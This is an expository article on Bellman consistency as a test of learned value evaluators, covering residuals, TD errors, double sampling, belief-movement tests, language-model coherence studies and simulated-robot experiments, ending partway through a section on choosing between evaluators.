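# Bellman consistency as a measure of a learned evaluator's coherence

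## Value functions, lookahead and the Bellman equation

A value function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, estimating how well things will go from there. Chess engines use one to rate positions. Bellman consistency, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, requires these numbers to agree with each other, so that the rating of a situation equals the rating obtained by looking one step ahead and rating the results.

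The clearest violations come from chess positions with only one legal move, for instance when the king is in check and has one square to go to. Because the player has no choice, the positions before and after the move must have the same value. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of superhuman strength, and found positions where its estimated chance of winning changed drastically after the forced move. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The check can find such errors without the true value of either position, which is useful when the engine plays better than anyone who might correct it.

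### States, actions and payoffs

Value functions are usually defined on a Markov decision process, which *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) defines by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking that action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. Setting γ = 1 means no discounting, which suits a game that is sure to end and gives a reward only at the end.

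A state must describe the situation fully enough that knowing its history would not improve predictions of what comes next. A chess position qualifies if it includes whose turn it is, the castling rights and a few other details.

A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. Its value at a state s is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from starting at s and following π from then on:

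Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over chance. The optimal value V⋆(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s.

A small example shows how these differ. From a state S the agent can go to L or R. At L it chooses between two endings, worth 0.2 and 0.6. R leads to a single ending worth 0.5. Each action has a certain outcome, and there are no intermediate rewards or discounting. The optimal values are 0.6 for L, 0.5 for R and 0.6 for S, since the best choice at S is to go to L. An agent that flips a coin at every choice averages 0.4 from L, 0.5 from R and 0.45 from S. Both sets of values are correct for their respective policies, so "the true value of L" is ambiguous until the policy followed from L onwards is specified. Below, it means the optimal value unless a policy is named.

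### The Bellman equation

The long sum in the definition of Vπ has a useful structure. Everything after the first reward is γ times the same kind of sum, started one step later from whichever state comes next. Averaging over the next state gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γVπ(s′) ], with a chosen by π

For the coin-flipper at S, this just means that 0.45 is halfway between 0.4 and 0.5. The equation is linear, with one unknown per state, so a computer can solve it directly for a small problem. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write the same relation for Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q is often more convenient for learning, because an agent can compare actions by their Q values without a model of where each action leads.

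When the agent is free to choose, the best action takes the place of the policy's action:

V⋆(s) = max over a of E[ r(s, a) + γV⋆(s′) ]

The reason the optimal value must satisfy this is less obvious. Bellman (1954) called it the principle of optimality in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*: whatever the first state and first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision produced. Suppose a plan went from S to L and then took the ending worth 0.2. Changing only the last step, to take the ending worth 0.6, would improve the whole plan, so the plan was not optimal.

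The equation follows from two inequalities. V⋆(s) is at least the right-hand side, because the agent could take the action that attains the maximum and play optimally from then on. It is also at most the right-hand side, because any policy has to begin with some action, and after that it can do no better than V⋆ at the next state.

Bellman's interest in this was practical. The classical way to solve a problem with many stages was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and take the best. Ten stages with ten options each make ten billion sequences, and the problem gets much harder if chance intervenes between decisions. Bellman pointed out that this method involves far more information than necessary. An agent that knows what to do in its current state doesn't need to know yet what it will do later, so the large problem can be split into many small ones, each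 concerning a single decision.

When a position has only one legal move, the Bellman equation has only one action to maximise over. If that move earns no reward and there is no chance or discounting, the equation reduces to V(s) = V(s′), provided both values are from the same player's perspective. Leela's evaluations sometimes violate this equality.

### The Bellman operator and its fixed point

Nothing stops anyone from putting the wrong numbers into the right-hand side of the equation. Take any function V that assigns numbers to states, correct or not, and compute

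(TV)(s) = max over a of E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

at every state. The result is a new function, TV, whose entries are the lookahead values of V. The rule T that turns V into TV is the Bellman operator. A fixed policy has an operator of its own, which uses the policy's action where T takes a maximum. In this language the Bellman equation becomes V = TV: a function satisfies it if T leaves the function unchanged, which makes the function a fixed point of T.

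When γ is below 1, exactly one function satisfies the Bellman equation. The proof also shows why looking ahead helps. Suppose two functions V and W differ by at most d at any state, and compare their lookahead values for one action. The reward is the same for both and cancels, leaving γ times an average of the gaps between V and W at the next states. That average is at most d, so the two lookahead values differ by at most γd. This bound holds for every action, so it also holds for the maximum over actions, and TV and TW differ by at most γd at every state.

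Mathematicians call an operator with this property a contraction, and Efroni and colleagues use the term for both T and its fixed-policy version. Any two fixed points must satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero, so T has at most one fixed point. V⋆ satisfies the equation, so it is that fixed point. Setting W = V⋆ in the same inequality shows that, for any V, applying T multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After h applications, the largest error is therefore at most γʰ times its initial value. This bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction after 44 applications when γ = 0.9, but only after 459 when γ = 0.99.

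Bellman already had the method of starting from a guess and applying T repeatedly, and he remarked that the physical background of a problem usually supplies the conditions for convergence. For example, he considers an owner of two gold mines who has a single machine. Each time the machine works in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks beyond repair and extracts nothing. The problem has no explicit discount factor, but the owner collects future gold only if the machine survives, so the survival probability multiplies all later gold, just as γ would.

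Without discounting, the argument fails. If a state's only action leads back to itself with no reward, its Bellman equation with γ = 1 is V(s) = V(s), which every number satisfies. The problem with states S, L and R is also undiscounted, but it has a unique solution because every path reaches an ending within two moves and the endings have fixed values. Applying T twice carries those values back to S, whatever numbers the states had at first.

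An agent that knew V⋆ would only need to look one step ahead and take the action with the highest lookahead value at each step. This rule is called the greedy policy, and it is always optimal when computed from V⋆.

### Evaluators that learn

For most interesting problems, nobody can compute V⋆, because doing so requires applying the Bellman operator to every state. Samuel, who described a checkers-playing program in the *IBM Journal* in 1959, estimated that exploring the game completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. The method in Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) was of no direct use on a problem of that size.

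Samuel's program used an approximate evaluator, a weighted sum of features of the position such as the balance of pieces, to score the positions a few moves ahead. It then worked backwards through the tree of moves, taking the highest score wherever the program was to move and the lowest wherever the opponent was, since the opponent could not be expected to help reach the highest-scoring position. This procedure, called minimax, extends the lookahead value to two-player games like chess.

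The program also learned by adjusting its weights to bring the score of the current position closer to the score at the end of the likely line of play. Samuel saw that an evaluator whose scores always matched its own lookahead would be as good as a search to the end of the game.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned the idea into a general theory of prediction and named Samuel's program as its earliest and best-known use. Suppose, in his example, that a weatherman predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each day's prediction with what happened. A temporal-difference method instead raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's prediction comes out higher. Sutton proved that such methods converge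 in some special cases, and argued that on most real prediction problems they need less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods and predict more accurately.

The weatherman has no actions to choose, so his problem is the fixed-policy case, with Saturday's outcome as the only reward. A temporal-difference method corrects his violation of the Bellman equation, as seen in a single week of weather.

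### One step ahead and two steps ahead

A learned evaluator usually satisfies the Bellman equation only roughly. Suppose one has learned the small problem from earlier and rates S at 0.7, L at 0.4 and R at 0.5, and suppose it rates all three endings correctly. Applying T once, and then again, gives these values:

| State | Evaluator, V | One step of lookahead, TV | Two steps, T²V | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
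| S | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent at S that looks one step ahead compares the evaluator's ratings of L and R, which are 0.4 and 0.5, and goes to R. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares the ending worth 0.6 beyond L with the 0.5 beyond R, and goes to L. The evaluator and the problem are the same in both cases, but the agent gets 0.1 less when it looks only one step ahead.

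Efroni and colleagues describe this for any depth h. An agent that searches h steps ahead and takes the first action of the best plan it finds is acting greedily, one step ahead, on V after h − 1 applications of T. In the table, a two-step search at S is a one-step search that uses the ratings of L and R from the TV column, so the extra depth replaces the bad rating of L with a good one.

The 0.7 rating of S doesn't affect either choice, because an agent at S considers only what follows S. The rating would matter if an earlier state offered S as an option, for example against a sure 0.65. A one-step search there would pick S and lose 0.05.

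One application of T also doesn't bring the rating of S closer to its true value. The rating goes from 0.1 too high to 0.1 too low, because the lookahead value of S uses the incorrect rating of L. The largest error does fall, from 0.2 at L to 0.1 at S, and the second application removes the remaining error.

Of the two wrong ratings, only the 0.4 at L could be an accurate forecast of bad play, because it is the correct value for an agent that will flip a coin between the endings. The 0.7 at S is higher than the value of any ending the agent can reach, so no way of playing would make it correct.

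## Measuring how far an evaluator disagrees with its own lookahead

The evaluator in the last table rates S at 0.7, but its ratings of L and R support only 0.5. The gap between a state's own rating and its lookahead value is the Bellman residual. When the agent is free to choose its actions, the residual at a state s is

V(s) − max over a of E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

and for a fixed policy π it is

V(s) − E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ], with a chosen by π

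The residual is positive when the evaluator rates a state higher than its ratings of the next states justify, and negative when it rates the state lower. Fujimoto and colleagues use this sign convention. Many textbooks, and papers such as *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), instead subtract the state's value from the lookahead value, which reverses the sign.

In the problem with states S, L and R, the residuals depend on whether the lookahead assumes the best action or a coin flip:

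| State | V | Lookahead, best action | Residual | Lookahead, coin flip | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Residuals from single transitions

Computing a residual exactly takes a list of every possible next state and its probability. An agent that is simply acting sees one next state at a time. If it moves from s to s′ and collects a reward r, it can compute the temporal-difference (TD) error of that transition:

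V(s) − ( r + γV(s′) )

When the coin-flipper leaves S, the TD error is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 if it goes to L and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 if it goes to R. The average is 0.25, which is the residual in the table. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the expected TD error at a state is always the residual, and that a single TD error equals the residual if both the environment and the policy are deterministic. Both are deterministic for a forced move in chess, so one subtraction gives the residual.

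The optimal-choice residual of V is harder to estimate by averaging over transitions, because it compares V(s) with the largest of several averages, one per action, and each transition gives information about only one of them. Q avoids this problem because the lookahead value of Q(s, a) is the average of r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum is inside the average, so each transition gives an unbiased estimate of the lookahead value.

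### From many residuals to one score

An evaluator has one residual per state, and several statistics can summarize these residuals in a single number. For the best-action residuals of +0.2, −0.2 and 0, the largest absolute value is 0.2, the mean absolute value is 0.13, and the root mean square is 0.16. The plain mean is zero because the two errors cancel.

Theorists prefer to measure the largest absolute difference between the evaluator and its lookahead over all states, because the contraction argument for the Bellman operator uses the largest gap between two functions. Nobody can measure this maximum in a large problem, where most states never come up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from logged data, therefore uses the mean squared difference over the states in the data, so the score depends on how the data was collected.

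Because of that dependence, a score can miss the residual that matters most. The agent that looks one step ahead from S never visits L, so a score computed from its own experience leaves out the −0.2 there. The survey bounds how much the score can change between sets of states. If a policy visits each state at most C times as often as the data did, its mean squared residual is at most C times the data's. If L has the only residual and makes up 1% of the data, the mean squared residual is 0.0004. For a policy that spends half its time in L, C is 50 and the mean squared residual is 0.02. If the data never include L, there is no bound. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites experiments in which the residual was a poor guide to good policies unless the sampled states matched those that an optimal policy visits.

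The residuals also depend on the scale of V. Multiplying all rewards and ratings by 100 multiplies every residual by 100 without making the evaluator any less consistent, so comparing two evaluators requires a common unit, such as the range of possible payoffs. A nonlinear rescaling can make a consistent evaluator look inconsistent. Suppose a chance event leads with equal probability to a position with a 90% chance of winning or to one with a 50% chance. The consistent rating is 70%, but an analyst who averages the log-odds and converts back gets 75% and would wrongly report an inconsistency. The Bellman equation averages expected payoffs, so V has to be on that scale whenever chance plays a part.

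Choosing the wrong policy for the lookahead can also make a correct evaluator look inconsistent. The coin-flipper's true values are 0.45 at S, 0.4 at L and 0.5 at R. If the lookahead takes the best action, their residuals are −0.05, −0.2 and 0. The true values of any policy give residuals of zero or below in this test, because the best action is at least as good as the policy's own. A negative residual may therefore just mean that the evaluator's values are for a weaker policy than the one used in the lookahead. A positive residual, like the +0.2 at S, can't be explained this way.

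Finally, computing the residual requires rewards and transition probabilities. In chess these come from the rules, and elsewhere they might come from a simulator, from data or from the agent's own model of the world. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, so its evaluator assigns a value of 0.7 to a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The residual is zero under the agent's own model, but if the coin is fair, it is +0.2 under the true probabilities. The first residual measures whether the agent's opinions are consistent with each other, while the second also depends on whether its opinion of the coin is right. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests language models for the first kind of consistency. It conditions a model's successive predictions only on answers that the model itself has generated, and requires that the prediction not drift systematically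 as more answers are added.

### Why chance inflates the squared TD error

The residual is the average TD error, but the average of the squared TD errors in a dataset overestimates the mean squared residual whenever chance is involved.

Suppose a fair coin decides between a won state with value 1 and a lost state with value 0. An evaluator that rates the state before the toss at 0.5 is exactly right, and its residual is zero. But its TD error is −0.5 after a win and +0.5 after a loss, so the mean squared TD error is 0.25. An evaluator that rates the state at 0.6 has TD errors of −0.4 and +0.6, with a mean square of 0.26. Of this, 0.01 is its squared residual and 0.25 comes from the randomness of the coin toss.

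*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the general relation when the state and action fix the reward:

mean squared TD error = squared residual + γ² × variance of V(s′)

An extra term like this is harmless in ordinary regression, where the noise in the data is the same whatever the predictor. According to the survey of offline learning, the term here depends on V itself, so an evaluator can reduce it by changing its ratings of the next states. Suppose A leads to B or C with equal probability, B always pays 1 and C always pays 0. The correct ratings are 0.5, 1 and 0, and their squared TD errors add up to 0.25 per episode, all of it from the first step. If the evaluator instead rates B at 0.9 and C at 0.1, the first step contributes 0.16 and the second 0.01. The total falls to 0.17, even though both changes make the evaluator less accurate and less consistent.

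As the survey recounts, Baird identified this problem in 1995 and proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state. Multiplying their two TD errors, instead of squaring one, gives the right answer on average. The need for two draws is why the literature calls this the double-sampling problem. For the rating of 0.6, the four equally likely products are 0.16, −0.24, −0.24 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.01. The remedy requires a simulator that can return to a state and draw again, which is impossible with only a log of past events. In deterministic environments both draws give the same next state, so one is enough.

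The survey also describes a correction for logged data by Antos and colleagues, who train a second function to predict r + γV(s′) from the current state and action, then subtract its mean squared error from the mean squared TD error. If the second function is good enough, its error comes only from chance, and the subtraction leaves the squared residual. A less accurate function makes the subtraction too large, so the evaluator looks more consistent than it is.

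*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) avoids squaring by multiplying each TD error by a weight that depends on the state, then averaging the products. Single transitions are enough because the average over next states is never squared. However, errors of opposite sign can cancel, as they do at S and L under equal weights. If S has a weight of +1 and L has a weight of −1, the products sum to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and both errors are detected. The paper therefore trains a function, the critic, to supply the weights.

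### When different states look alike

Even unlimited data may not determine the residual. Suppose that A in the last example is really two states, A₁ and A₂, which look identical to the evaluator. Each episode starts in one of them with equal probability. A₁ always leads to B, and A₂ always leads to C. The data are the same as before, because what looks like A is followed half the time by B and a payoff of 1, and half the time by C and no payoff.

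The residuals are different, however. When a coin decided what followed A, the evaluator with ratings of 0.5, 1 and 0 had no residual anywhere. Now it has residuals of −0.5 at A₁ and +0.5 at A₂, because each has only one possible successor. Every transition is now deterministic, so the squared TD errors equal the squared residuals, and the distorted ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 give the smaller value, 0.17 against 0.25. So we can't even tell from the data which of the two evaluators is more consistent.

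Sutton and Barto used a counterexample of this type in their 2018 textbook to argue that the Bellman error is not learnable. *Generalizing the Projected Bellman Error Objective for Nonlinear Value Estimation*, a set of slides, attributes the difficulty to defining the error on quantities that the data do not contain. It proposes an "identifiable" version that uses only what is observable, here by averaging over everything that looks like A. Under this definition, the ratings of 0.5, 1 and 0 have no residual in either environment. This definition seems better for judging whether an evaluator contradicts itself, because an evaluator that gets the same input for A₁ and A₂ cannot rate them differently.

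The projected Bellman error is a related measure for evaluators too simple to express their own lookahead values. For example, a chess evaluator that only counts pieces must give the same rating to two positions with the same count, even if their lookahead values are 0.4 and 0.6. If the positions are equally common, a shared rating of 0.5 gives the smallest mean square residual, with residuals of +0.1 and −0.1. The projected Bellman error ignores this unavoidable disagreement. It replaces the residuals with the closest function the evaluator could represent, which here is zero at both positions, and measures the size of that function. An evaluator can therefore have a projected error of zero and still disagree with its lookahead, as long as its limited form prevents it from correcting the disagreement. Fujimoto and colleagues omitted the projection because their deep networks were flexible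 enough to reach low Bellman error directly.

### A test that needs only the ratings

In some settings, the ratings alone can show that an evaluator is inconsistent. Suppose the only payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss at the end, without discounting, so that V is the probability of winning. If the players follow the policy that V evaluates, consistency requires the ratings to be a martingale, meaning that the expected next rating, given the ratings so far, equals the current one. Individual ratings can still rise or fall. But if an evaluator's ratings of 0.8 are followed by lower ratings on average, it is inconsistent and should have given those positions a lower rating in the first place.

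*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this property into a test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in the rating, and uncertainty as V(1 − V), which is highest at 0.5 and zero once the outcome is certain. For a consistent evaluator, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Frequent large changes in the rating are therefore consistent only if, on average, they bring it correspondingly closer to 0 or 1.

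In their example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and rates the chance of two heads. The table adds a second evaluator, which overreacts to a first head by going to 0.7 instead of 0.5:

| Tosses | Consistent ratings | Movement | Overreacting ratings | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.7, 1 | 0.2925 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.7, 0 | 0.6925 |
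| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | | 0.2775 |

Both evaluators start with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and end with none. The consistent one moves by that amount on average, and the overreacting one moves by 0.09 more.

A little algebra connects this to the residual. If V is the current rating and V′ the next, the movement in one step minus the reduction in uncertainty is

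(V′ − V)² − [ V(1 − V) − V′(1 − V′) ] = (2V − 1)(V − V′)

In this setting V − V′ is the TD error, and its average is the residual. The movement test therefore averages the residuals, weighting each by 2V − 1. The weight is positive above 0.5 and negative below, so excess movement means that ratings tend to fall back towards 0.5. The weight is zero at 0.5, and Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the test would miss an evaluator that always jumped from 0.5 to 0.75, although its errors would be obvious to anyone who looked at them. Residuals on the two sides of 0.5 can also cancel.

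The test requires a known scale. Someone whose estimate of a quantity swings repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 is almost certainly irrational if the quantity must turn out to be 0 or 1, but perhaps not if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. When the quantity can take values other than 0 and 1, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in variance, which cannot be calculated from the estimates alone. This matters for chess, where an expected score of 0.5 could mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing.

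Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to an algorithm from the website Fangraphs that estimates the home team's chance of winning after each play of a baseball game. Over all games from 2006 to 2010, its estimates moved slightly less than they should have, given how much certainty they gained. The forecasts that thousands of people made about geopolitical events moved about 20% too much.

Noise in the ratings biases the test towards finding excess movement. If each reading of V contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds 0.02 to the expected movement at every step but doesn't change the average reduction in uncertainty. Over fifty steps it adds 1.0, four times the largest possible uncertainty. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for such noise when they tested five frontier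 language models choosing laboratory experiments. A judge model read each model's reasoning and estimated that model's beliefs about the best candidates. These beliefs still moved too much after the correction.

Akke and colleagues also regressed each change in belief on the belief before it, a test from *Martingale Score* (2025). The slope should be zero. A positive slope means high beliefs rise further and low ones fall further, which that paper calls entrenchment. Noise pushes the slope down, because a belief that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time. After they corrected for this too, the slopes were negative, again indicating overreaction. Earlier work had found entrenchment, but in models that kept reasoning without receiving new data.

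### Calibration and repeated samples

An evaluator is calibrated if its ratings match the frequencies of outcomes, so that 70% of the states it rates at 0.7 lead to a win. A calibrated evaluator can still disagree with its lookahead. In the two-coin game, suppose the evaluator keeps its rating at 0.25 after the first toss, whatever the result. A quarter of those games end with two heads, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its residual is −0.25 after a head and +0.25 after a tail. It also passes the movement test, because the test can't distinguish the two states when they have the same rating. Conversely, an evaluator whose ratings fit its own mistaken model of a biased coin has no residual under that model but is badly calibrated.

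Much of the recent work on the coherence of language models measures how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, which is a different property from Bellman consistency. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually took at least 30 samples per task and split the error into bias, which comes from consistently wrong answers, and variance, which comes from scatter. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that is variance. Across their tasks, it rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but, in several settings, higher error-incoherence on hard ones.

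This differs from Bellman consistency in two ways. Measuring bias requires a correct answer, whereas computing a residual requires only the evaluator's own ratings, the rewards and the transitions. The samples also all concern one question, whereas a residual links the ratings of different states. The evaluator from the first table could rate S at 0.7 every time and still have a residual of +0.2. Conversely, an agent that rates two actions equally may choose between them at random, so its answers vary, but either choice satisfies the Bellman equation.

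Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, make the same point about indifference and add that a coherent model can give varied answers to an ambiguous question. They also criticise Hägele and colleagues' metric. Using the released code, they found that it gives the maximum score of 1.000 to a model that answers correctly 8 times out of 9, because all of that model's error comes from variance, but only 0.125 to a model that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9. As a model improves, it makes fewer consistent mistakes, so variance can become a larger share of its error even if its answers vary less. On the same data, four other measures of variation all fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. The reported trend for hard questions is therefore weak evidence that larger models are less coherent, even if coherence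 only means giving the same answer each time.

Their alternative uses 175 questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a contradiction. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had a judge model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Frontier models held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average, compared with about 2.4 for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. This measures self-contradiction, but only between answers to the same question. A model could answer every question consistently and still value a situation differently from what its valuations of the next situations imply.

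Sampling noise does affect measured residuals, though. If a language model rates S at 0.6 once and 0.8 the next time, squaring the difference between single ratings of S and its successor states adds the variance of the ratings to the squared residual, much as a coin toss adds to the squared TD error. Averaging many samples at each state before taking the difference removes most of this added variance.

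## Why a consistent evaluator can still be wrong

A residual compares two ratings, and both may be wrong. If both are too high or both are too low by similar amounts, the residual is small, however far the ratings are from the true values.

To see how the errors cancel, take a fixed policy π and write Δ(s) for the value error at s, so that V(s) = Vπ(s) + Δ(s). The lookahead value of s is then

E[ r(s, a) + γVπ(s′) ] + γE[ Δ(s′) ]

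The first term equals Vπ(s), because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation. Subtracting the whole expression from V(s) leaves

residual at s = Δ(s) − γE[ Δ(s′) ]

Fujimoto and colleagues use this identity to argue that residuals are a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose an evaluator rates every state exactly 1 too high. Its residual is 1 − γ everywhere, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A second evaluator is also off by 1 at every state, but each error is independently as likely to be too high as too low. The error at the next state is then as likely to enlarge the residual as to shrink it, so the absolute residual averages 1. The two evaluators are equally inaccurate, but the second's residuals are a hundred times as large on average.

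A less accurate evaluator can even have smaller residuals than a more accurate one. An evaluator that rates every state 100 too high has a residual of 1 everywhere. One with independent errors of plus or minus 1.99 has an average absolute residual of 1.99, although its errors are about a fiftieth of the size.

### From residuals back to value errors

The identity can be rearranged as Δ(s) = residual at s + γE[ Δ(s′) ]. This is a Bellman equation with the residual in place of the reward, so the value error at s is the total discounted residual that the policy meets from s onwards:

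Δ(s₀) = E[ residual at s₀ + γ × residual at s₁ + γ² × residual at s₂ + … ]

If every residual is at most ε in absolute value, this sum is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). The identity also implies that no residual exceeds 1 + γ times the largest value error. The largest value error therefore lies between the largest residual divided by 1 + γ and the largest residual divided by 1 − γ.

Fujimoto and colleagues give the same limits for averages over the states that the policy visits. With γ = 0.99, the average value error can be from about 0.5 to 100 times the average absolute residual. It reaches the upper limit when the error is the same in every state, and the lower limit when two states always lead to each other and have errors of equal size and opposite sign.

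The limits on averages hold if every visit in a complete episode counts equally. In Fujimoto and colleagues' proposition, each visit has γ times the weight of the one before, and the upper limit can then fail. Suppose a corridor has 300 states and only the last has a nonzero residual. With each step back from the end, the value error is multiplied by γ and the weight of the visit is divided by γ, so all 300 states contribute equally and the average value error is 300 times the average residual.

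### Residuals on incomplete data

The sum runs over every state the policy will visit, but a dataset often contains only some of them. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, s₀ and s₁, and no rewards, so the true values are all 0. The data contain one transition, from s₀ to s₁. An evaluator that rates s₀ at C and s₁ at C/γ has a residual of C − γ(C/γ) = 0 on this transition, yet its value error can be arbitrarily large because C can be any number. Conversely, an evaluator that rates s₀ at 0 and s₁ at −C/γ has no value error at s₀ but a residual of C there.

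The same thing can happen whenever the policy can reach a state or take an action that is missing from the data. More data from the same source may not help. For example, a program that learns from games against itself may never encounter positions that its style of play avoids.

The situation is different when states are missing only because a random sample happened to leave them out. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization*, Maillard, Munos and colleagues (2010) studied evaluators that are weighted sums of features, using Baird's method of drawing two next states from a simulator. An evaluator with almost no residual on the sample can still have large residuals elsewhere. But Maillard and colleagues proved that, if no feature is redundant, the gap between the measured and true mean squared residual shrinks in proportion to 1/√n once the number of sampled states n is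 large enough. Their resulting bound on value error also requires the sampling to cover the states that the policy goes on to visit, and is infinite otherwise.

### An experiment with simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these problems occur in practice, using five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each robot they took a fully trained policy and compared three methods of learning its value function, usually from a million recorded transitions:

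- Bellman residual minimisation reduces the squared TD errors directly, by adjusting the ratings on both sides of the Bellman equation.
- Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), but takes Q(s′, a′) from a separate copy of the evaluator. The copy follows the trained evaluator slowly, so each update changes only the left-hand side.
- Monte Carlo estimation trains the evaluator to match the discounted rewards that actually followed.

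The simulator and the policy were both deterministic, so each TD error was exactly a Bellman residual. The researchers could also compute the true values almost exactly by resetting the simulator to a recorded state and action and running the policy for 1,000 steps.

Some of the data came from the policy itself and some from noisy versions of it. At noise level 0.5, half of the actions were random, and the others had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows the results for two of the robots at the extremes, with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

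| Robot and data | Residual minimisation, mean squared residual | Residual minimisation, value error | Fitted Q-evaluation, mean squared residual | Fitted Q-evaluation, value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

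On the noisiest HalfCheetah data, fitted Q-evaluation had 1,600 times the mean squared residual of residual minimisation but half its value error. The root mean square residual was 12 for fitted Q-evaluation and 0.3 for residual minimisation, both less than 1% of the average true value of about 1,382.

Missing data must explain most of the 0.50. If residuals had averaged 0.3 along the policy's own path, the value error could have been at most about 30, or 2% of the average true value. The noise made every recorded action different from the one the policy would have taken, so the Q(s′, a′) on the right-hand side was always the rating of an action missing from the data, like the rating of s₁ in the two-state case. Residual minimisation could adjust this rating to match the left-hand side, whether or not the result was accurate. On noisy data, the ratings it produced tended to be closer to the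 value of the noisy behaviour than to that of the policy being evaluated.

Fitted Q-evaluation can't reduce its error in this way because the right-hand side is fixed during each update. It works more like repeated application of the Bellman operator. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an exact update reduces the largest value error on the data as long as the errors at the next states, after averaging and discounting, are smaller than it. The method therefore depends on the evaluator generalising well to actions it hasn't seen, which it may not do. Several runs diverged on HalfCheetah with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, and the reported averages exclude them. Excluding these runs makes the comparison of the two methods less reliable, but it doesn't affect the finding that an evaluator can have tiny residuals and large value errors.

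They also trained evaluators on a single complete run of the policy to test shared bias without missing data. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average absolute residual of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39, a ratio of 57. Monte Carlo estimation had a larger residual of 2.76 but a value error of only 2.75. On Hopper, another of the robots, the ratio for residual minimisation was 77, not far below the theoretical limit of 100.

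Residuals were more informative when all the evaluators came from the same method. The researchers' explanation is that one method tends to produce similar biases each time, so differences in residual reflect differences in accuracy. Across 60 evaluators per robot, tested on the policy's own behaviour, the correlation between residual and value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 for residual minimisation. For fitted Q-evaluation it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four robots but only 0.11 on Humanoid, even after the researchers removed the 30% of evaluators with the largest residuals as outliers. On data with a noise level of 0.1, however, the correlation for residual minimisation was negative for all five robots, so evaluators with smaller residuals tended to be less accurate.

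### Using residuals to choose between evaluators

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) had reached a similar conclusion about policies. It compared minimising the residual with directly maximising the policy's average value, and found that the residual's usefulness depended on which states were sampled, except in problems where that choice made little difference.

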